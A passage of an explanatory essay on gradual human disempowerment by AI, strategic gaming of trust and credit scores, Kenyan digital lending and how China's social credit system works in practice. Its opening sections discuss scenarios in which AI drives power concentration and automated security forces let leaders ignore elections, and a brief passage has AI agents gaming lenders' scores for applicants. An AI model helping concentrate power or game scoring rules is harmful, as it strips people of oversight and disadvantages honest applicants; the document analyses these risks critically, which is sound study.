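Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Governments have had to worry that people will protest and that police officers or soldiers will refuse orders. Automated security forces could remove both worries. A president who lost an election might then be able to stay in office without persuading any human to help.

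The reply in *How to Count AIs* does not explain why a government that no longer needed its voters would keep obeying them. Still, the vote is a strong answer for the near future, when governments will need workers and taxpayers as much as they do now. People could use it to set up taxes, public shareholdings and limits on automated policing before their leverage declines. The disagreement is about timing, and neither paper estimates how long people have to do this.

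### How the loss could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can do harm through the same connections that many people hope will keep them in check. The state can regulate firms that stop serving people, and if the state fails, an angry public can replace the government. But a company that makes money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would slow it down, and some on persuading the public that the rules are unnecessary. If it succeeds, it has more to spend the next time. Their main historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking.

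Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread widely without doing its human audience any good. This is the most speculative part of the paper.

The tobacco industry delayed action for decades, but many governments eventually banned its advertising and taxed its products heavily. This weakens the example's support for the fourth premise, because it is evidence that checks between institutions can recover. A defender of the premise could answer that smokers were also workers, taxpayers and voters, so states had reasons to care whether they lived. People nobody needed might wait longer for help, so the fourth premise depends a good deal on the third.

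### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct attack on the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In his view, they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He also thinks they give too little detail about the recurring ways people and institutions respond to a technology and change its course.

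One such mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI in five years may strike or elect a government hostile to AI long before any agent can replace them. Jedlička calls social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". He also expects movements for and against AI to organise, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. Events could then take different paths or reverse, instead of following the single long decline in the gradual scenarios.

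The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one area weakens resistance in another. They also propose limits on AI's autonomy and ownership of assets. But they treat opposition mainly as something that AI wears down. They don't work through cases such as a general strike or a successful anti-AI party, which makes it hard to judge how likely the slide is.

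Jedlička's historical material doesn't settle the matter either. He uses weapons to show that people shape technology, and cites the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. Yet the case he develops is the growth of the military-industrial complex, in which governments and companies kept paying for more weapons. Human choices mattered, but competition still pushed most of them in one direction. Conflict over AI might also give governments a reason to automate their police sooner. Jedlička's argument makes a single smooth decline less believable, though some less smooth declines could lead to the same outcome.

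### What 272 experts estimated

No survey has tested the four premises directly. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. It covered 24 risks, and experts gave estimates only for those in which they claimed expertise.

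For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they do now, with no extra measures to address the risks of AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

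Three of the risks overlap with the disempowerment argument. The first is power centralisation, which the study defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with mitigations. The second is competitive dynamics, in which a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it 17%, or 7% with mitigations. The third, loss of human agency and autonomy, is the closest to the argument and covers people handing key decisions to AI. It was not among the five most severe risks, and its estimated chance of catastrophe with mitigations was between 5% and 10%. One expert gave it 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment as a reason.

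These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the threshold for catastrophe is fairly low. One participant calculated that it would be reached if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if the future went well for society as a whole. The panel may also lean towards concern, because its members were AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

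The study could also understate the risk because five years is a short period for a process that is supposed to be gradual, and Saeri and colleagues note that slow social changes are harder to place on the scale than attacks. The study is not independent support for the argument, either. When Saeri and colleagues discuss why some risks persist despite mitigations, they cite Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that power has been spread out because economies and states needed people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists the replacement of human labour as one possible structural cause and suggests labour protections and competition policy as responses. The experts did not estimate how likely that mechanism is.

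### A simulation with no people in it

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) uses an agent-based model, a program in which many simple simulated agents follow rules and the researcher observes the patterns that emerge. The four types of agent were cooperators, defectors, free riders who exploit others' efforts, and "super-reciprocators" who amplify cooperation. Astobiza varied conditions such as crowding, resources and the network connecting the agents, and tracked 12 measures over 157,097 iterations.

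The agents reached a strong consensus when population density was below 0.4 and split into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only if resources stayed at or above 6 on the model's own scale. Alignment, a measure of how far the agents' behaviour converged, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37. In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, an article about the project, Astobiza applies these results to society, arguing that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at aligning and optimising. He compares the simulated agents to AI hiring systems, which he says gain consistency but lose the variety of human judgement.

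The model cannot support that conclusion because all its agents are artificial, and it includes no people who could lose work or influence to machines. "Alignment" here means that the agents resemble each other, not that they do what humans want. The thresholds of 0.4 and 6 have no known equivalents in a real economy. The article also describes agents giving up their individuality under high stress, which is hard to reconcile with an alignment score that barely changed in any scenario. The size of the simulation is unclear because the article refers to 157,000 agents, while the paper's abstract refers to 157,097 iterations. The abstract also warns against mistaking the patterns for genuine intelligence or understanding.

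A more relevant simulation would include people who own shares, pay taxes, vote and go on strike, and would let firms choose between hiring them and using agents. It could test whether the four premises lead to disempowerment, and how fast voters would have to act to prevent it. But the result would probably depend on what the modeller assumed, such as whether strikes still worked once agents could do the strikers' jobs, and whether voters always taxed the agents in time.

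## What scores of people optimise and how people respond

Even an economy that still needs people does not need them all equally. A landlord with forty applicants may use scores to estimate who will pay and how much each would bring in. Once applicants learn what raises their score, they have a reason to change whatever the score measures.

### Trust and value as formulas

In its simplest form, a trust score is a probability, *p*. For a tenant, *p* might be the chance that she pays all her rent until the lease ends. A value score brings in money:

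value = *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss − cost of service

The gain is what the scorer earns if the person behaves as wanted, and the loss is what a bad outcome costs. The scorer pays the cost of service either way.

Suppose a bad tenancy costs a landlord $8,000 in unpaid rent, repairs and legal fees, and serving a tenant costs $50. One applicant has a 95% chance of paying and would bring in $600, because she plans to stay for years. Her value score is 0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 8,000 − 50, or $120. Another applicant has a 99% chance of paying but would bring in only $150, because he will leave after a few months. His value score is 0.99 × 150 − 0.01 × 8,000 − 50, or $18.50. She therefore ranks above him on value, even though he has the higher trust score.

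By the same formula, the landlord needs *p* to be at least (loss + cost) ÷ (gain + loss) to break even, which is 93.6% for an applicant who would bring in $600 and 98.8% for one who would bring in $150. A short-stay applicant with a 98% chance of paying would therefore lose the landlord $63 on average. If rejected, he might conclude that the landlord thought him unreliable, although he is more likely to pay than the woman who got the flat.

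### What the formula leaves out

Neither score includes what the flat is worth to the tenant. The landlord's $120 stays the same whether a refusal leaves the tenant with a longer commute or makes her lose her new job.

A person's value score can rise as their position gets worse. Suppose the applicant with the 99% chance has no other offers and agrees to pay $450 more over the lease. The gain from him rises to $600 and his value score to $464, although he is poorer and no more reliable than before.

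Lenders' and borrowers' interests overlap, since a loan that isn't repaid is usually bad for both. But a lender can also profit from a group in which many people default, if the rest pay enough. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe how this works in Kenya, where 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers. A product lead at a bank told them that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers will not repay, so lenders have to "use the good customers to take care of the bad customers". If a quarter of borrowers default and the lender loses the whole loan each time, it must earn a third of a loan from each of the others to break even, so reliable borrowers whom it can't tell apart from likely defaulters pay for the defaults.

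### Proxies and gaming

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so scorers use proxies, measured features that stand in for something else. A proxy can be wrong from the start. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe a Nairobi start-up, under the pseudonym Moonshot, that assumed people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay small loans. An employee recalls that borrowers repaid only about 20%. People with high cash flow didn't mind the small penalties, and they had loans from five or six lenders to manage.

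A good proxy can also stop working once people know about it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill the attic with books nobody reads. Raising one's score without improving what the score is meant to measure is called *gaming*.

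Suppose a school admits children from homes with many books. Of 100 applicants, 50 come from such homes and 40 of them are strong students, while 10 of the other 50 are strong students. The school admits the first group, so 80% of the children it admits are strong students. The next year, 30 of the families with few books buy enough to get their children admitted. If these families are typical of their group, six of their children are strong students, so the school now admits 80 children, of whom 46, or 58%, are strong students. The number of books used to be informative because families hadn't bought them to get their children admitted. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

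The law does not always hold. If only the keenest parents bought books, and their children tended to be strong students, the purchases would help identify those students. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) includes a simulation in which gaming improves predictions for this reason.

The real cases it collects are less encouraging. When a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one, to look poorer, by 16% in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

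### Raising the bar

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant", in a set-up known as strategic classification. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost. He wants to be accepted without spending too much, while Jury wants its decisions to be right about his original features. Because Jury moves first, it can choose a rule that allows for the gaming it expects.

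Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 600, and people at 600 or above really are good borrowers. Passing is worth $100 to each applicant, and cosmetic changes, such as opening unneeded accounts, cost $3 a point. An applicant who is 33 points short will spend $99 to pass, but one who is 34 points short would have to spend $102 and won't bother. The lender therefore accepts everyone who started at 567 or above. If it expects this, it can raise the cutoff by 33 points.

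| Score before gaming | Bar at 600 | Bar at 633 |
|---|---|---|
| 567 | Spends $99 and passes | Fails |
| 599 | Spends $3 and passes | Fails, as passing would cost $102 |
| 600 | Passes free | Spends $99 and passes |
| 620 | Passes free | Spends $39 and passes |
| 633 | Passes free | Passes free |

With the higher bar, the lender again accepts exactly the people who started at 600 or above. But honest people now have to make cosmetic changes to be accepted. The person who started at 600 spends $99 to get a benefit worth $100, and the spending produces nothing useful.

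Finding the best rule is harder with many features than with one score. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. They also give an efficient method for simpler cost structures, such as the price of extra books. They tried this method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. They modelled the spammers' costs and responses, so the experiment did not test how real spammers would react.

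Milli, Miller and colleagues object in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) that such work considers only the institution's interests. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. If five good borrowers start with scores of 600, 610, 620, 630 and 640, the burden is zero with the bar at 600. With the bar at 633, they spend $99, $69, $39, $9 and nothing, an average of about $43.

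Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever it costs people more to look like better risks. If an institution facing gaming becomes more accurate than it would be with the ordinary bar, the social burden rises. They suggest choosing a bar in between. A bar of 616 would cost the person at 600 only $48, but people who started at 583 could then reach it by gaming.

They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. AI agents could create such a gap. Suppose some applicants have an agent that makes the same cosmetic changes for $1 a point. They can raise their scores by 99 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 699. A good borrower at 600 who has an agent still spends $99, and everyone up to 698 must now spend something to pass. A good borrower without an agent still pays $3 a point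 and can't afford to pass unless she starts at 666 or higher. The lender might see her failure as evidence that she is a bad risk.

These results assume that everyone calculates perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) warns that rules based on this assumption can do great harm if people behave differently. In the example, if half of the good borrowers refuse on principle to game their scores, or don't know how, a bar of 633 rejects everyone in that half who started between 600 and 632, including some of the lender's most honest applicants.

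People can also respond to a score by improving rather than gaming it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) examines how a firm might encourage this. If paying bills on time raised the score for $2 a point, most applicants would do that rather than spend $3 a point on a cosmetic change, and the lender would have less reason to raise the cutoff. A scorer can therefore do some good by choosing features that are easy to improve honestly and hard to fake. The employer's rating in the tenant's case is not such a feature, because she could have improved it only by leaving her father without care.

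### Predictions that change what they predict

A score can also affect people who never try to influence it. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that inform decisions and so change the outcomes they predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that strategic classification is a special case.

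Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the lender expected no defaults. The lender charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and the extra interest raises the actual default rate by half the expected rate. If the lender predicts 10%, then 15% default. If it corrects the prediction to 15%, it charges more, and 17.5% default. With further corrections, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, because the prediction fits the outcomes it helps to produce and the lender has no reason to revise it.

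A stable prediction can still be a bad one. Suppose that a group of borrowers would default 5% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one. A lender that predicts 5% and charges the low rate will be right, but so will one that predicts 30% and charges the high rate. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong with the harsher policy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that, in the extreme case, a predictor can pass demanding tests of calibration and still have the worst possible performative risk, which is its average error once people have reacted to it. A scoring company's record of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence that its scores do no harm. The auditor would also need to know what would have happened to the same people under a different score.

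Many companies deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data, but the predictions may never settle. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the three economists' paper, simulates this with three behaviours, one of which is informative but easy to fake. The first model relies on that behaviour, and its squared error rises from 0.25 on the training data to about 4,200 once people respond. The retrained model ignores the behaviour, so people stop faking it, and the next model relies on it again. This cycle is still going after 1,000 rounds. A rule designed with gaming in mind has an error of about 7 on the original data, and its error stays near 7 in use. The economists chose the numbers to show how bad the problem can get, so the simulation is little evidence of how often it happens.

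*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for a stable point. It argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, and that institutions should keep responding to those changes instead of treating them as a technical problem. The borrowers stuck at 20% partly support this argument, because a lender that looked only for stability would have no reason to help them. But the simulation shows that technical work matters too, since a model that accounts for gaming can avoid very large errors.

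### An experiment with 1,557 phone users

Björkegren and colleagues also tested gaming with real people in Kenya. Lenders there offer small loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made.

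In some weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These weeks showed that people could change their text messages more easily than their calls, and their outgoing calls more easily than their incoming ones. Later, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner", or for appearing to have another trait, such as intelligence. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the formula for these guesses, and whether it was a standard formula or one adjusted for people gaming it.

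People needed to see the formula to game it well. Among those who knew only the goal, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula, though most of the individual estimates were not statistically significant. Disclosure raised the standard formula's typical payment error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The adjusted formula's error was $4.13 when participants could see it, 9.3% higher than the standard formula's error when it was secret.

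So transparency made the formulas perform worse, and good design removed more than half of that loss. The percentages may not carry over to actual lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so the formulas were poor guides to begin with. They also used at most three features, to fit on a small screen, and a formula with 20 would be harder to work out. On the other hand, a borrower who urgently needs money has more reason to try than a volunteer earning a few dollars a week.

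Participants also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. Milli and colleagues worry about such differences because a lender that raises its threshold to counter people who are good at gaming also raises it for everyone else.

Keeping the formula secret is the usual defence. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy robust, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching whom it accepts. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day.

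Secrecy also leaves honest applicants unsure what to change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes explanations of what a rejected applicant could do differently, such as cancelling her credit cards. That advice could help someone who spends too much, but it would equally help someone gaming the score.

### What lenders in Nairobi say

The fieldwork by Mwesigwa and colleagues describes real lending but does not measure borrowers' behaviour. Between February and November 2025, Mwesigwa followed four start-ups in Nairobi and conducted 32 interviews with 30 people, mostly data scientists, bankers and others on the lenders' side.

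A data scientist at a large bank said that customers who knew account activity counted could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more. The bank responded by limiting how much this activity could affect the score, and now bases 85% of the final score on credit bureau data. Moonshot looks for suspicious patterns, such as a phone used for 20 loan applications in ten days with four different numbers. It also checks whether other people borrow from the same phone. Sharing a phone is common in the Kenyan countryside and among poorer people in cities, so this check can count against honest borrowers, much as a higher threshold does.

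Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that lenders adapt their models to the world and also try to change the world to suit them. The interviews are good evidence that lenders expect gaming and redesign their scores because of it. They are weaker evidence about how many borrowers change their behaviour, since lenders may blame gaming when the model is bad. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed getting larger loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. Some may only be making their accounts look better to lenders, but others may end up with savings they would not otherwise have had.

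Penalties for default may do more to get loans repaid than predictions of who will default. In 2022 the Kenyan government launched the Hustler Fund, which lends small sums to people whom banks consider too risky. According to an engineering manager at a large telecoms company, the fund's designers ignored signals such as gambling and account turnover, and nobody reported defaulters to the credit bureaus. He put the repayment rate at well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans in general. A lower rate is what one would expect if the threat of a bad record makes people repay. But the fund also accepted people whom other lenders had turned away, and the manager said businesses treated it as a political promise from the start, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

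### Ratings at work

In platform work, customers do much of the scoring. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber ask passengers to rate drivers from one to five stars, and a driver whose average falls too low can lose access to the app. The rating works as a trust score, but it measures whether passengers were pleased.

Suppose a platform removes drivers whose average falls below 4.6. A driver has an average of 4.62 from 50 ratings. Then two passengers stuck in the same traffic jam each give her one star, which brings her down to 4.48. If everyone after them gives her five stars, she needs 16 more rides to get back to 4.6. She can't control traffic, so she works on what she can control, such as handing out bottled water or putting up with a rude passenger. Some of this makes the ride better. But a passenger who is late for a flight may also give five stars to a driver who speeds, and then the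 rating rewards something the platform claims to discourage.

Passengers can also change how they rate drivers. Kind passengers will give five stars for an ordinary ride if they know that four might lose the driver her job. Ratings then bunch near the top, and small differences between them, many due to luck, determine who keeps working. Raising the cut-off would make this worse by giving passengers even more reason to be generous.

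A platform could reduce these problems by asking specific questions, such as whether the driver kept to the speed limit, and by ignoring complaints about traffic. It could also have a person review the file before removing anyone. These measures cost money, and under the value formula the platform will pay for them only if a good driver is expensive to replace.

### The case for scoring

Anyone who objects to scores has to say what should replace them, because lenders and buyers will still judge strangers somehow. Under British rule, banks in East Africa preferred to lend to Asian merchants. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a 1961 World Bank report that found British bankers didn't mix socially with Africans and so couldn't judge whether they were creditworthy. A score based on phone payments can also discriminate, but it doesn't require the applicant to know a banker.

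Scoring may also reach people who have never had a bank loan. A draft report for the World Bank and the International Finance Corporation, which Mwesigwa and colleagues saw, put the share of small Kenyan businesses with credit bureau data at 40%. It estimated that other data, such as mobile payment records, could raise the share to 75%. That figure counts businesses that would have a file, and some of those added would get a bad score and no loan. Still, a shopkeeper with three years of steady mobile payments would have a record to show a lender.

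Scores also make it possible to start small. In the value formula, a low *p* greatly reduces the value only when the loss is large. A lender that gives a stranger $4 risks only $4, and if he repays, it has a reason to lend him more. Moonshot similarly offers a riskier borrower a lower limit instead of rejecting him. The tenant has no such option, because a landlord can't let her a small part of a flat as a trial.

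Trade between strangers depends on records of this kind too. Suppose an online seller could take $100 from a buyer and send nothing. If her good rating earns her an extra $5 on each sale and she expects to make 40 more, cheating would cost her $200 in future income. She therefore has a reason to be honest with a buyer she will never meet, even if the buyer knows nothing about her character. The reason disappears if she is about to retire, or if she can open a new account with a clean record.

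The ability to start again also protects people from old mistakes, and many credit systems take it away. By 2020, Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than $2. A government official said on an online talk show that such a record lasts seven years. A lender loses very little on a debt of less than $2, but the borrower may go without credit for much longer than it would take her to earn the money.

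## What China's social credit system does in practice

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, credit records and local experiments. In *China’s social credit score*, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, calls the system highly fragmented, barely digitalised and mainly concerned with businesses. Many people imagine that every Chinese citizen has one number that rises and falls with their behaviour, much as in "Nosedive", but MERICS says such a score "simply does not exist".

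China's social credit system began in the early 2000s and drew on foreign credit scores such as FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany. The main plans for the system did not mention scoring individuals on a large scale, though some Chinese cities and companies do give people points. In WIRED UK's *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* (2022), the analyst Samantha Hoffman describes what someone finds on a government credit website as more a record than a score.

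### The separate parts

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to build the system between 2014 and 2020. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, its main purpose by 2021 was to enforce existing laws and regulations. "Credit" therefore covers much more than loans. 朝阳市人大常委会's *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a city regulation from Liaoning province, defines social credit as the state of meeting one's legal and contractual duties. Under this definition, someone who has never borrowed money can have bad credit for ignoring a court order.

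| Part | Who runs it | Form | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of people who defy judgments | Courts | Blacklist | Travel, luxury spending, public jobs |
| Sector blacklists | Ministries and regulators | Blacklists | Licences, public contracts, some careers |
| Financial credit records | Central bank | Record | Loans |
| Company risk grades | Market regulators | Grade | How often inspectors visit |
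| Local points schemes | Some city governments | Score | Discounts, promotion, police attention |
| Commercial scores | Technology firms | Score | Access to credit |

The best-known commercial score is Sesame Credit, which belongs to Jack Ma's Ant Group. AIplusInfo's *chinas social credit system* describes it as unofficial. A customer can have a poor Sesame score without being on any government list. WIRED UK likewise distinguishes a low local score from a government blacklisting.

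The state's most extensive grading applies to firms. Regulators in Fujian province have sorted 2.28 million companies into four risk classes, according to the provincial newspaper 福建日报's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026). They mostly leave the 598,000 companies in class A alone, inspect those in class B at most once a year and watch classes C and D closely. The grade is a fairly mild trust score, since it mainly affects how often a company is inspected. In April 2026 the State Council issued a plan for a unified evaluation of companies' credit. The plan, summarised in LexisNexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026), covers enterprises, not individuals.

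### A debtor goes on the list and comes off it

The courts' list has the harshest consequences for ordinary people. Suppose a shop owner named Chen owes a supplier 200,000 yuan (about $29,000). The supplier sues and wins, Chen doesn't pay, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court can then limit her spending, which stops her from buying airline and high-speed rail tickets.

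This order does not put her on the blacklist. Fujian's courts have imposed spending limits about 425,000 times since the start of 2025 but have made only 94,000 blacklist entries. Whether Chen joins the list depends on why she hasn't paid. A table of national blacklists from the city of Yinchuan, 银川市人民政府's *严重失信主体名单汇总*, gives six grounds for listing a debtor:

- refusing to comply with a judgment despite being able to;
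- obstructing enforcement, for example with forged evidence or threats;
- evading it through sham lawsuits or by hiding assets;
- breaking the rules on reporting property;
- breaking a spending limit;
- refusing without good reason to honour a settlement.

If Chen has nothing left, the court should not list her. China's Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), adds in its annual report that debtors who are willing to pay, and may be able to, can get a grace period. But if Chen has moved 150,000 yuan to her brother's account, the court lists her for hiding assets, and her name and part of her identity number go online. Besides facing the travel ban, she can't get a civil service job, set up a financial company or supply the government.

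Nobody calculates a score at any point. When Chen pays what she owes, the court removes her name from the list. Credit China, the government's main public credit website, must then stop displaying the entry within three working days of receiving the court's update.

Some debtors ignore the restrictions. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man surnamed Gu who bought air and high-speed rail tickets anyway and took 25 trips abroad. He spent 300,000 yuan on travel, upscale massage parlours and donations to video game streamers. The court had frozen his bank account, so he linked his parents-in-law's cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers. He was eventually convicted, one of 4,461 people whom Chinese courts held criminally responsible for defying rulings in 2025.

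### How many people are listed, and whether they pay

The Supreme People's Court's 2026 report gives no total for the list. It reports that the number of people listed fell by 5.2% in 2025, after a fall in 2024 that Beijing Review describes as the first in a decade. It isn't clear whether these figures count everyone on the list or only those added during the year, and Cao's article describes them both ways.

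Courts in Fujian, which has about 3% of China's population, made 94,000 entries in about 19 months. If the province is typical, courts across the country make around two million entries a year, or one for every 700 people. This is not an estimate of how many people are on the list today, because some people may account for several entries and others stay listed for years.

Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, called the decline a "positive signal" that enforcement and the social credit system are having an effect. That may be true, but the courts also avoid listing people who can't pay and give others more time, which would shrink the list even if no debtor behaved differently. A better indicator in the court's report is the share of civil judgments that people obeyed without enforcement, which rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025. That rise could also reflect more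 mediation or a different mix of cases. A convincing test would compare similar debtors in courts that adopted the lenient rules at different times.

The tax authorities' blacklist provides firmer evidence that some of those listed will pay to get off. The authorities removed 12,028 entries in the first nine months of 2026, according to *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (刘, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. They removed 1,219 of these early because the offenders had paid their taxes, late fees and fines. The payments totaled 1.355 billion yuan, or about 1.1 million yuan per offender, which is a large sum to pay voluntarily. But some offenders might have paid without the blacklist, and about nine in ten of the entries were not removed early.

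### Penalties that many agencies share

A tax blacklist matters more because other agencies use it too. The system's slogan is "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere", and agencies apply it by signing agreements to punish the same people. One such agreement, the National Development and Reform Commission's *关于对统计领域严重失信企业及其有关人员开展联合惩戒的合作备忘录（修订版）*, covers companies that seriously break the rules on statistics. Its 44 signatories include the central bank, the aviation and tobacco regulators and the All-China Women's Federation.

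These agreements bring blacklists close to social scoring, because a breach in one area leads to worse treatment in another. An employer who cheats migrant workers of their wages can lose the right to bid for public contracts, a penalty that is at least connected to how he runs his business. Barring a shopkeeper from the civil service for defying a court judgment over a furniture bill is harder to justify.

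The central government has tried to limit the penalties agencies impose. A national list of permitted penalties, 国家发展改革委's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), contains 14 measures in three classes. Some take away rights, such as the right to leave the country or enter an industry. Others are administrative, such as closer supervision or the loss of eligibility for an award. The rest are decisions that private organisations make, such as a bank lending more cautiously. Agencies may not reduce someone's rights through penalties that are not on the list, unless a law or central policy allows it, and no department may create a blacklist on its own authority.

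A companion catalogue, 国家发展改革委's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), limits what agencies may put in a credit record to 13 kinds of information. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that new editions replaced both documents in 2026, with the same numbers of measures and categories, and will last two years. The limits are real, but local legislatures can still add penalties, and the 13 categories include broad ones such as "compliance with laws and regulations".

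China also continues to create new blacklists. In July 2026, its financial regulator published rules for a list of seriously dishonest people and firms in finance, and the rules took effect on 1 October. The grounds for listing include obtaining loans by fraud, obtaining a licence by deception or bribery, and having a business licence revoked. *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (赵, 2026) reports that the regulator must warn people before listing them and let them respond, and that they can apply for removal after a year if they meet three conditions. Yet Lou Feipeng, a researcher at a state-owned bank, expects the rules to constrain the careers of people in finance for life. He may be right if employers remember a listing after the regulator has removed it.

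### How long a bad record lasts

National rules on "credit repair", meaning the removal of a bad record and its penalties after someone has put things right, took effect on 1 April 2026. The rules make repair a legal right, with some exceptions, and set how long a record stays public. A notice from the city of Wugang, 舞钢市社会信用体系建设领导小组办公室's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), reproduces them in full.

| Type of breach | Shortest display | Longest display |
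|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a warning | Normally none | 3 months |
| Ordinary, such as a fairly large fine | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious, such as a revoked licence | 1 year | 3 years |

After three months, a bakery with a fairly large fine for breaking food rules could apply to have the record taken down if it had paid the fine, corrected the problem and publicly promised that its documents were genuine. Credit China should normally give it a result within ten working days and may not charge a fee. If the bakery lied, it could not apply again for three years. Credit China's website does not normally publish individuals' bad records, although other laws can require publication elsewhere, as with the courts' list.

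The rules are less generous to firms that think they did nothing wrong. If the bakery appeals against its fine, the record normally stays public until the appeal is over, and the bakery may have lost customers by then. Companies that sell credit information must update their copies after a repair, and the authorities can stop sharing data with those that don't.

Repair is common, at least for businesses. In Beijing alone, 285,000 businesses had records repaired in the first half of 2026, according to the state broadcaster's report *企业失信怎么补救？* (央视新闻, 2026). Some cases were trivial. For instance, a company that forgot to file its annual report now comes off the list of irregular businesses automatically once it files.

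The central bank made a similar offer to individual borrowers. It promised in a notice to lenders (中国人民银行, 2025) to stop displaying overdue loans of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The policy is far more lenient than Kenya's, where records of tiny debts last seven years, but it did not help borrowers who remained too poor to repay.

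A record can be hidden without being deleted. *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper 经济日报, explains that true repair changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" but never erases the facts. People with repaired records therefore depend on others not using what they may still know.

### Points for good behaviour

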